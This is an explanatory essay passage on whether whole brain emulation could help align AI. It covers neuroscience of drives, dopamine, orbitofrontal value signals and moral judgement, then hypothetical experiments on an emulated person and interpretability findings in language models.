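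Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns during a person's life. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would like to have. But thousands of studies have already examined the cortex, and a static map of the whole brain shows what an animal knows rather than how it works out something new. A map would therefore teach developers little that they couldn't already learn.

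The steering subsystem, by contrast, contains a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that researchers characterise about ten groups a year, so if there are 3,000, the work would take 300 years. A map could help them choose which groups to study first, and Byrnes hopes the results would help people design AI with good motives. He also argues that developers can build powerful AI without understanding human drives, so they have little reason to do this work themselves.

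The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds neurotechnology and AI safety research, has been more favourable to emulation itself. In May 2024 it brought 60 experts to Berkeley for a two-day workshop chaired by Allison Duettmann and Anders Sandberg. The announcement raised the possibility of speeding up emulation so that software minds derived from people could help reduce the danger from unaligned AI.

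Workshop participants considered both detailed copies and low-fidelity ones, which would combine partial knowledge of the brain with AI methods. According to Foresight's summary, supporters of the low-fidelity approach expect it to be faster and cheaper. This approach is also very close to what the 2026 post warns against. The announcement of a later Foresight workshop lists insight into building more human-like general AI as a possible benefit. The benefit depends on whether the insight concerns human motives or only human ability.

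Schons began studying brain emulation mainly to reduce risks from AI, but he now doubts that brain models could help align it, given how fast AI is developing.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of when general AI will arrive. In the discussion, the post's author thinks it is more likely than not over 20 years away, while Byrnes puts the chance of that below 50%. AI's results in 2026 support the shorter estimates. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by 2040 or 2050, which could be too late to influence the first general AI. He argues that starting now is still worthwhile because the work takes many years and people may need the map later.

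Researchers also disagree about how useful an incomplete emulation would be. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agrees with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a small improvement in technology would take emulations from working badly to working well. This is compatible with the warning about partial emulations, because a copy too damaged to act as a person could still contain a learning rule worth extracting. None of the worm or fly models described earlier provides a clear example of this, and most cannot learn at all. A better test would be whether an accurate model of learning in a mouse's cortex improves an ordinary AI system.

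The harm also depends on what other people would discover anyway. The review *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade studying how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. If such projects find the cortex's learning algorithm first, emulation researchers would have less to leak, but if those projects fail, a successful emulation project could make a much larger difference to AI.

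Byrnes's proposal also depends on the claim that a map of the steering subsystem would help explain human motives. He acknowledges that a connectome would not by itself show which cells are responsible for compassion. Researchers would also need a theory of what to look for and experiments on living animals to test it.

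## Where value judgements are made in the brain

A better understanding of innate drives would explain only part of what people call values. Suppose a hungry person who thinks eating meat is wrong walks past a burger stall. Their hunger is an innate drive. The smell makes them expect pleasure, an expectation they learned from eating burgers years ago. If they buy a burger instead of a bean wrap, they are choosing between options. Their belief that eating meat is wrong is a considered moral judgement, which they may still hold while eating the burger.

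These four things can conflict, and they depend on partly different brain areas. An emulation could therefore reproduce some and get others wrong.

| What people call a value | In the example | Areas that researchers link to it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate drive | Hunger | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Learned expectation of reward | Expecting the burger to taste good | Dopamine neurons, striatum, amygdala |
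| Choice between options | Buying the burger | Orbitofrontal cortex and several others |
| Considered moral judgement | Thinking that eating meat is wrong | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, right temporoparietal junction and others |

### How dopamine teaches expectations

Animals learn what to expect partly from being wrong. A reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the animal expected:

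δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received. V(s) is the future reward it expected in its previous situation, s, and V(s′) is the future reward it expects in its new situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then adds a fraction α of the error, δ, to its old expectation, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

Suppose a bell rings and is followed by juice worth 10 units, then no further reward. If α is 0.2, the first juice produces an error of 10 and raises the bell's value from 0 to 2. The next juice produces an error of 8 and raises it to 3.6. After ten rounds the bell has a value of 8.9, so the juice is hardly a surprise. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −8.9. The bell still comes without warning, so it now produces a positive error.

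In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts juice, the neurons respond to the signal instead, and they fall quiet if the juice doesn't come.

A prediction error measures how much a reward differs from what a person expected, not how much they value it. When someone gets a thing they love and fully expected, the error is close to zero. A researcher looking only at dopamine bursts could therefore miss what matters most in someone's daily life.

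The formula also does not specify the source of r, which need not be food or drink. In songbirds, the reward depends on a comparison inside the brain and on who is listening. An essay in Asterisk on Steven Byrnes's theory describes young songbirds that memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the memorised song or strays further from it. When a bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals.

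The brain may have more than one signal for how well things are going. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. An emulation that treated dopamine as a single signal would probably learn the wrong things.

### Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

Economic models of choice assume that people compare options on a single scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* points out that if people do this, something in the nervous system ought to represent that scale.

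In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found a candidate site for value judgements in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. They recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The researchers used these choices to calculate an exchange rate between the juices, which let them express every offer in the same units. For example, if a monkey chose one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, a drop of grape was worth three of apple.

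*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron from this experiment. Offer value cells tracked the value of one particular juice on offer, chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey picked, and taste cells showed which juice that was. Their activity didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose.

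Later experiments found similar signals when rewards differed in probability, delay or the effort they required. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and neurons in the same area tracked this trade-off. Brain scans of people have found value-related activity there during choices between money and food, and when people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of saving them in hypothetical rescues. The activity in people often appears closer to the middle of the brain than in monkeys, and researchers don't know why.

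The signals also change with an animal's needs. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons that respond to a smell associated with a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The animal still associates the smell with the juice, but it is no longer thirsty.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that a neuron's response to apple juice did not depend on whether the alternative was grape juice or water. This matters because someone who chooses by comparing fixed values must choose consistently. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C.

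However, the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. A neuron that fires between 0 and 20 times a second might use that range for offers worth 0 to 4 drops in one session and 0 to 10 drops in another. Ten spikes a second would then mean 2 drops in the first session and 5 in the second. Anyone reading such a neuron in an emulation would need to know what the emulation had recently been offered.

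These signals also appear to affect choices. A monkey that has eaten its fill of one food normally switches to another, but switches much less after damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study in which people with orbitofrontal damage made inconsistent choices between foods more often than healthy people did. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that electrical stimulation of the area has since linked the offer value signals to choices more directly.

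### One scale of value or many

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value at all. Many neurons become more active as value rises, but this doesn't establish that they encode it. A larger offer of juice may also make a monkey more attentive or excited, which could explain the activity. An animal could also learn to choose well without storing values, by strengthening its tendency to repeat whatever worked.

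Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. The researchers favour the view that it represents how a task or situation works, which helps an animal predict outcomes and their value. The experiment with the well-fed monkeys fits either theory, because a monkey with brain damage might be unable to work out the food's new value, or unable to foresee that it will be less enjoyable.

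Attempts to switch off the orbitofrontal cortex have produced conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the medial part of the area in rats did not change their choices. This is weaker evidence against the value theory than it seems, because Padoa-Schioppa and Cai place the relevant signals in the central part of the area and cite evidence that rats represent value differently from monkeys. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists three other brain regions that carry value signals, and interfering with any of these regions also affects choices. The orbitofrontal cortex is therefore unlikely to be the only place where the brain weighs options.

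A different objection is that people have no single scale of value to represent. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a university choosing between a strong researcher and a strong teacher. The university can rank the candidates on research or on teaching, but the paper argues that it has no higher scale for deciding how much teaching makes up for a given amount of research. In this account, people instead compare options by whatever standard fits their current goal, or by how the options rank.

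Ranking can lead to inconsistent choices, for example when someone compares flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three features.

| Rank | Rent | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose a person compares apartments two at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of rent, size and location. A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and location, and C beats A on location and size. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of fixed values for the three apartments could describe these preferences.

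Choices between juices are weak evidence against Walasek and Brown, because both options quench thirst. Choices between juice and pictures, or food and money, are harder for them to explain. They could reply that the brain builds a temporary scale for each task, which would fit how orbitofrontal neurons adjust their range.

A better test would check whether a person's exchange rates between goods agree across settings. If someone treats an hour with a friend as worth $50, and $50 as worth two hours of quiet, a universal scale predicts that they will treat an hour with the friend as worth two hours of quiet. A copy of someone who fails this test should fail it too, so building the copy with a single consistent scale would change the person.

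### Moral judgement after damage and stimulation

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, also affects moral judgement. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of people with damage to this region, links that damage to apathy, indecision and poor judgement.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The patients had broadly normal intelligence but showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere.

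Each participant judged 50 imaginary scenarios. Eighteen involved no moral question. Eleven involved less direct harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, and the other 21 involved more personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The groups differed only on the 13 personal scenarios where healthy people or the other patients disagreed among themselves, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save a group of people. On these, the odds that a patient would approve were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. For example, if healthy people approved 40% of the time, the patients would approve about 76% of the time. On the eight easy cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients always said no.

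Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. The rules against harming people and in favour of saving more of them conflict only in the hard cases, where horror at the act normally helps people decide between them.

The study had only six patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the difference from healthy people was on the edge of statistical significance. The word "utilitarian" may also mislead. Someone who agrees to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people may care no more than anyone else about the five, and may just feel less horror at pushing. Koenigs and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with similar damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, even though this left them with nothing. They attribute the rejections to the patients' poorly controlled anger.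 Evidently these patients were not calculating the best outcome in every situation.

Moral judgement also requires an idea of what other people were thinking. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that helps people reason about others' beliefs. Suppose someone puts sugar in a friend's coffee, believing it to be poison. Volunteers judged failed attempts like this more permissible when the pulses targeted this area than when they targeted a control site.

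The two experiments had fewer than 20 volunteers each, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. They also aren't evidence that the pulses changed what the volunteers cared about. A person who gives less weight to the poisoner's intention and more to the friend's good health could judge the poisoner less harshly while caring just as much about the friend. An emulation could likewise make bad moral judgements because it misread people, even if its motives were exactly those of the person it copied.

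### How innate drives could respond to learned ideas

None of these experiments explains why people care about one another. Byrnes's answer builds on the division between a steering subsystem, which contains innate drives, and a learning subsystem, which starts with almost no knowledge. A person can feel hurt by a colleague's remark, but genes cannot specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent colleagues or remarks. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint now in its third version, Byrnes sketches how innate circuits might still respond to such learned ideas.

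Fear of spiders is a simpler case. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem has a crude detector for small skittering shapes, and that activating it makes a person jittery. Groups of neurons in the striatum and amygdala learn to predict this reaction from whatever the cortex is representing. They adjust their predictions using the difference between the actual and predicted reactions, much as in the dopamine formula, except that they predict arousal rather than reward. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to activate these neurons, and their output can itself make the person jittery.

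The detector also forces the person to pay attention to the spider. Otherwise the predictors might associate the jitters with whatever the person had been daydreaming about.

Byrnes explains social feelings by adding detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people. When a detector fires, it briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations, and the cortex's model of feelings then settles on whatever best fits the other person. For a fraction of a second, predictors that learned from one's own feelings respond to the other person's.

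The steering subsystem could turn this into compassion or spite. In simplified form,

reward = a × f × p

where p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. If a friend is in pain, with a = 1, f = 1 and p = −2, the reward is −2, and the person wants the pain to stop. If an enemy is in the same pain, with f = −1, the reward is +2, and the person enjoys it.

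Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. People would therefore often feel the reward when others are pleased with them in particular, and learn to seek it. Byrnes considers the desire to be liked central to both status-seeking and following social norms.

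The evidence for this proposal is uneven. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution stored many separate instincts there, but these areas also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require specialised cells anyway. Other researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant. This is good evidence for an innate social drive, but it doesn't test Byrnes's explanation of empathy.

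Rats free trapped companions, but only those they feel friendly towards. In the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes concedes that the rats may simply find a happy squeak rewarding. He is confident about the detectors and predictors but describes the particular social circuits as "much more new and speculative".

The proposal does fit the patients with prefrontal damage. Byrnes guesses that the predictors that respond to other people's feelings are in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. Damage there could leave someone able to describe another person's pain without reacting to it.

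### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher influenced by Byrnes, gives innate drives a much smaller role. He thinks human values are mostly concepts, such as justice or loyalty, that people learn through language and culture. The cortex stores these concepts and links them to each other and to good or bad feelings, and the prefrontal cortex uses them to guide plans.

Millidge argues that innate rewards specify little of what people value. Food, water and shelter matter enormously to someone who lacks them. Once people have them, the remaining rewards are sparse and often give no clear guidance, so people decide what to do using goals taken from their learned picture of the world. This would explain why people can change their values after reading a book, hold values that contradict one another, and act against values they sincerely profess. Millidge describes the account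 as highly speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Byrnes and Millidge agree that innate rewards and learned concepts both contribute to value judgements. They disagree about whether a learned value still needs support from a drive. Byrnes thinks someone might keep caring about justice partly because fairness earns approval, or because injustice makes people they like suffer, whereas Millidge thinks the concept of justice can guide behaviour largely by itself.

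Studying people who grow up with little access to language, such as some deaf children whose families do not sign, could be one way to test the two accounts. Millidge's account predicts that their values would differ greatly from other people's, especially the abstract ones, while Byrnes's predicts that compassion, spite and the wish for approval would develop much as usual. Researchers would have to separate the effects of missing language from those of isolation, which often comes with it.

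Another test would follow people who came to care about something unpopular, such as the welfare of shrimp, because of an argument. If they still made sacrifices for it years later, in private and without feeling sympathy for the animals, that would support Millidge's view. Byrnes could reply that they were imagining the approval of someone they admire, since the predictors in his theory respond to thoughts as well as to people who are present. The test would therefore be more informative if researchers could also measure activity in the proposed social circuits.

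Studies of brain damage already provide some evidence. Koenigs and colleagues note that patients injured as adults still know social and moral norms, even though their social emotions are weak. But in 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults with prefrontal damage from infancy who behaved badly and reasoned poorly about moral questions. Emotional reactions may therefore be more important for acquiring moral concepts than for remembering them. Two patients are too few to settle the matter, and their damage was to the cortex, which both accounts consider essential.

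### Motives that outlast their cause

A drive often has to persist after the event that triggered it. In 2024 Mountoufaris and colleagues studied aggression in mice, which depends on a group of neurons in the hypothalamus. Activity in this group can rise to any level within a range and stay close to it, a pattern mathematicians call a line attractor. Mice are more aggressive when the level is higher.

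Feedback between neurons could produce such persistence. Let x be the group's activity, τ the time it takes to fade without feedback, and w the strength of the feedback:

τ dx/dt = −x + wx

The activity then fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is a tenth of a second and w is 0.99, the time constant is 10 seconds. If w falls to 0.98, the time constant drops to 5 seconds, and if w rises above 1, the activity grows without limit. Fast connections would therefore need very precise strengths to sustain a mood. A chemical signal that lasts 10 seconds does not need such precision. With w = 0.5, the time constant is 20 seconds, and changing w by 0.01 hardly affects it.

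Mountoufaris and colleagues used gene editing in adult mice to disrupt these neurons' receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin. The mice attacked less, and the neurons' activity no longer persisted in the same way. The neurons' overall activity fell only slightly, and they still responded differently to different behaviours.

This is a serious problem for inferring motives from a wiring map. The experiment targeted receptors, not connections, so maps of an edited mouse and a normal one could look much the same unless the scan also labelled the receptors. A short test of the emulated neurons might also miss the error, because they would respond almost normally to each event and the copy would differ only in calming down too soon. Nobody knows how many human motives depend on neuropeptides in this way, but grudges and attachments last far longer than a mouse's aggression.

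### A cortex without drives

Since ability is easier to test than motivation, builders might get the cortex working first. They could end up with an emulated cortex that reasons well but has no hypothalamus or brainstem to provide human motivation. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem makes up less than a tenth of the brain's volume, so builders would be tempted to leave it out because it is hard to get right, not because it takes too much computing power to run.

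The dopamine formula gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose the original person expected 10 units of reward from an evening with friends. If the copy keeps its learned expectations but has no source of reward, r is always zero, and each evening falls short of what the copy expected. With α at 0.2, the expectation falls to 8 after one evening and 1.1 after ten. The copy would want to see its friends at first, but would gradually lose that desire.

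The builders could prevent this by switching off learning, but then the copy couldn't learn anything new about what is worth doing. They could also supply their own reward, such as 10 units for every problem solved. The copy might still remember that it used to like people, but it would come to want problems to solve.

Millidge's account gives more reason for hope about such a copy. If the cortex stores most of a person's values as concepts, the copy might keep planning around kindness and justice for some time. That would depend on how well those concepts can guide behaviour without innate drives, which he and Byrnes disagree about.

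A cortex-only copy could also pass a badly chosen test of its values. The patients with prefrontal damage answered normally on 37 of the 50 scenarios, including every easy moral case. The copy would lack far more of the brain than these patients, whose hypothalamus and brainstem were presumably intact, but it could still recite moral rules correctly. Its builders would need to test it on hard cases and observe its behaviour as well as its answers.

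### Whether the body has values too

Another argument is that even a perfect copy of the brain would leave out some of a person's values, because the body has goals of its own. It keeps temperature, blood sugar and acidity within narrow limits, using mechanisms that the person isn't aware of and couldn't describe. These goals can conflict with the person's wishes. For example, a fever can help the body fight an infection while the patient only wants to feel cooler. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight, so on this view a brain emulation would omit most of what a human being is organised to protect.

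This is a very broad use of the word "value". A thermostat also keeps a temperature within limits, but few people would say it values warmth. An emulation would have no blood, so the goal of keeping blood sugar steady would not apply to it.

The body is more plausibly a source of the signals from which the brain builds its motives. Hunger and fatigue signal the body's state, and all six of Koenigs's patients had abnormal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. In Byrnes's explanation of empathy, the brain learns to recognise feelings from its own body before it attributes them to anyone else. If he is right, an emulation whose crude virtual body never produced a racing heart or a tight stomach might gradually lose its sense of what other people feel.

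## What an emulation would let researchers measure about values

If researchers had a faithful emulation of one person, with working drives and a virtual body good enough to support them, they could run experiments on its decisions that nobody could run on a living person.

Researchers could record the state of every modelled neuron, since the computer has to calculate it anyway to run the emulation. Electrodes in a patient's brain pick up only a tiny fraction of its neurons. Saving every neuron's voltage at every 0.1-millisecond step would take about 1.7 petabytes for each second of brain activity, at two bytes per voltage. Saving only the spikes would take less than a terabyte if neurons fire once a second on average.

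The ability to restart an emulation matters more, because a living person who hears the same question twice remembers the first time. Researchers could save an emulation's state before the question and return to it as often as they liked, to see how the same person would have responded to a different question. Experiments on living people usually reveal only the average effect. Suppose 50% of one group donates after reading one charity appeal, and 60% of a similar group donates after reading another. The results would look the same whether the second appeal won over 10% of people and put off nobody, or won over 30% and put off 20%.

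A restarted emulation would repeat itself exactly if it received the same inputs and the same random numbers, which the program uses to imitate the brain's noise. Different random numbers, or a small change in input such as a cough in the next room, could change what the person decides in a single run. Researchers would therefore need to run each version many times and compare how often the person made each choice.

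### One donation, decided 600 times

Ruth is a hypothetical emulated woman with $1,000 to spend. A charity that treats children for malaria asks her for $100. Researchers save her state just before the appeal and run the next ten minutes 100 times, with different random noise each time. They then do five more sets of 100 runs, changing one thing in each set. The results below are invented.

| What Ruth experiences | Donations in 100 runs |
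|---|---|
| Original appeal: 90 of every 100 treated children recover | 70 |
| Changed wording: 10 of every 100 treated children do not recover | 45 |
| Original appeal, with altered mood chemistry | 50 |
| Original appeal, after a question about her rent instead of before it | 68 |
| Original appeal, plus evidence that the treatment does not work | 8 |
| Original appeal, plus a guarantee that nobody will learn her choice | 66 |

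The first row measures stability. Ruth's state before the appeal makes donating likely but not certain: she donates in 70 of 100 runs, and noise alone leads her to refuse in the other 30. The standard error of the 70% figure is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between 70 and 68, but almost certainly not the difference between 70 and 45.

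Both wordings give the same facts, so the fall to 45 means that Ruth's choice depends on how the charity presents them. The second wording might still have changed a belief, because she could take it as a sign that the charity is worried about its results. Researchers could check by asking each copy how well she thinks the treatment works. If the answers match across the two wordings, the change in wording probably affected how she felt about the appeal rather than what she believed.

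They could also look for the cause inside the brain by recording a group of neurons during a run with the first wording, then imposing that activity on the same neurons during runs with the second. If donations rose back to about 70, those neurons would account for most of the effect. If nothing changed, the researchers would try another group.

The mood experiment would show that chemistry affects the decision, but not how. Lower serotonin, for example, might make Ruth care less about the children or worry more about her own money. The size of the chemical change matters too. If a shift no larger than her usual variation from morning to evening cut donations by 20 points, her generosity would depend heavily on when someone asked. If it took a much larger shift, the experiment would be more like giving her a drug.

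Restarting the emulation helps most with studying question order, because a living person can hear two questions for the first time in only one order. In this example, the order makes no clear difference. If donations had fallen to 40 when Ruth thought about her rent first, her answer would depend partly on what was already on her mind.

The last two rows test her reasons. Ruth almost stops donating when she learns that the treatment doesn't work, so she gives mainly to help the children. Privacy hardly affects her giving, which suggests that she isn't trying to impress anyone. Byrnes could answer that she is imagining someone's approval, but in an emulation researchers could silence the social circuits he proposes and see whether she still gives.

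The 600 runs would cost about $940,000 at the earlier estimate of $9,400 per hour of emulated thought. They would measure Ruth's generosity at only one moment. To learn whether she is usually generous, researchers would have to start from many saved states, including some in which she was hungry, tired or grieving.

### Full access to a microprocessor

These experiments would show what changes Ruth's decision, but not how her brain reaches it. Complete recordings of her brain might not explain that either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip and could not adequately explain how it processes information, even though they could record all of its activity.

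Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. A simulation based on this map could run the original video games, so Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring map, working copy and record of every part's activity that brain emulation researchers want. They treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three kinds of behaviour.

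In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The 186 perform simple operations, such as steps in addition, that only one of the games happened to need while starting up, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

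Their other methods also found real patterns and missed how the chip works.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors respond strongly to certain brightness levels | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
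| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How it carries out instructions |

None of the methods produced the explanation an engineering student could give: the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

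Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain, because the two are very different. They used mostly classic methods and could test the chip only with the games. They think disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. It would also have helped to know in advance that processors contain adding circuits.

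Researchers could give Ruth simple tasks, but they have no list of the circuits to look for. Silencing her neurons one at a time would mostly identify those she needs to understand the question or say yes. Even a single ten-minute run per neuron would cost about $135 trillion in total. Researchers would need a theory to choose which groups of neurons to test.

### What researchers can read in artificial networks

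Artificial neural networks are a more recent test of how much full access can reveal, because their developers can read every number in them and rerun them easily. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resembles the test of Ruth's mood.

Researchers had a language model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across the stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions to get a pattern specific to that one, which they called an emotion vector. They then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. Each pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity,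 the kind of rating used in chess.

Next, the researchers added an emotion vector to the model's activity while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

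This is good evidence that the patterns affect the model's stated preferences. But Sofroniew and colleagues attached each emotion to particular options, whereas a change in Ruth's mood would affect how she felt about both giving the money and keeping it. They also found no sign in the model's activity of a lasting emotional state like a person's bad mood. Running the same 4,032 comparisons on an emulated person, at ten seconds each, would cost about $105,000 per emotion.

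Researchers disagree about how readable neural networks are. Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the 90% estimate as part of a working hypothesis, and it depends on what counts as one job.

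Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Being able to read individual neurons does not make a whole decision easy to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each word or word fragment rose about twentyfold. In the commentary *how emotions affect llms*, Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, notes that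 researchers can inspect every component of such a model, but the principles by which the components work together remain unclear.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from this long-held aim towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not express and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The shift at Anthropic suggests that researchers studying an emulation would find useful partial explanations, like the emotion vectors, long before a complete one. It doesn't show that a complete explanation is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons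 include the urgency of current safety problems.

### An emulation as a specimen of human values

Some supporters of emulation want researchers to study an emulation as a working example of human values when deciding how AI should behave. This would need far fewer copies than a workforce of emulated people. The Foresight Institute's report on its 2024 workshop describes a similar hope, that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature enough to help align AI with human values. It also suggests that building what psychologists already know about empathy into AI could be cheaper and faster than emulation.

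The case for studying an emulation is stronger if people do not know their own values well. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had actually chosen looked solemn.

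Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that people's choices look inconsistent because several systems in the brain compete to make them. A habit system repeats whatever worked before, and a goal-directed system predicts what each action will lead to. Suppose the brain weighs them like this:

value of an option = w × (goal-directed value) + (1 − w) × (habit value)

Suppose Ruth's goal-directed system values donating at 6 and keeping the money at 5, while her habit system values them at 2 and 6. If w is 0.9, donating scores 5.6 and keeping the money scores 5.1, so she donates. If she is tired and w falls to 0.5, the scores are 4 and 5.5, so she keeps the money, even though neither system's values have changed.

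Muehlhauser and Helm think the goal-directed system might contain a consistent set of preferences that researchers could extract directly. Their paper sets aside AI based on human brains, but an emulation would be a good way to test this idea. Researchers could weaken the habit system in some copies and see whether those copies made more consistent choices. The choices might not become more consistent, since people may have no single scale of value in any system.

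The first objection to the specimen proposal in 2026 is that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing. This objection is strong if AI mainly needs to know what people approve of. But the photograph experiment shows the weakness of relying on text, because a model trained on people's explanations learns their mistaken ones too. Researchers could use an emulation as a check by asking a language model to predict how Ruth would respond to each appeal, then comparing its predictions with the results of the runs.

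Skeptics also point out that researchers can interview living people and run experiments on them without killing anyone. Such experiments produced the evidence that people misreport their reasons. Brain research could also explain much about reward and motivation long before anyone finishes an emulation. An emulation would therefore add most to studies that need one person's whole brain and the ability to restart it, such as the test of question order.

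If the brain's machinery for values is fairly separate from the rest, researchers might learn how it works and apply that knowledge elsewhere. If nearly every part of the brain contributes, they might be able to observe the emulated person's values only by running the whole emulation. They could still ask it questions, but this would be expensive and wouldn't give AI developers a simpler description of those values to use.

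Another objection is that one person is a small sample. A thousand runs of Ruth reveal a lot about Ruth and almost nothing about how much people differ. Suppose researchers scan n randomly chosen people and all of them have some trait. The largest share of exceptions in the population that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is 95% for one person, 26% for ten and 9.5% for thirty. Each additional specimen would require another destructive scan, and people willing to undergo one may be unusual in other ways. Even so, a single specimen can disprove a claim about everyone, or reveal a mechanism that researchers could then look for in living people.

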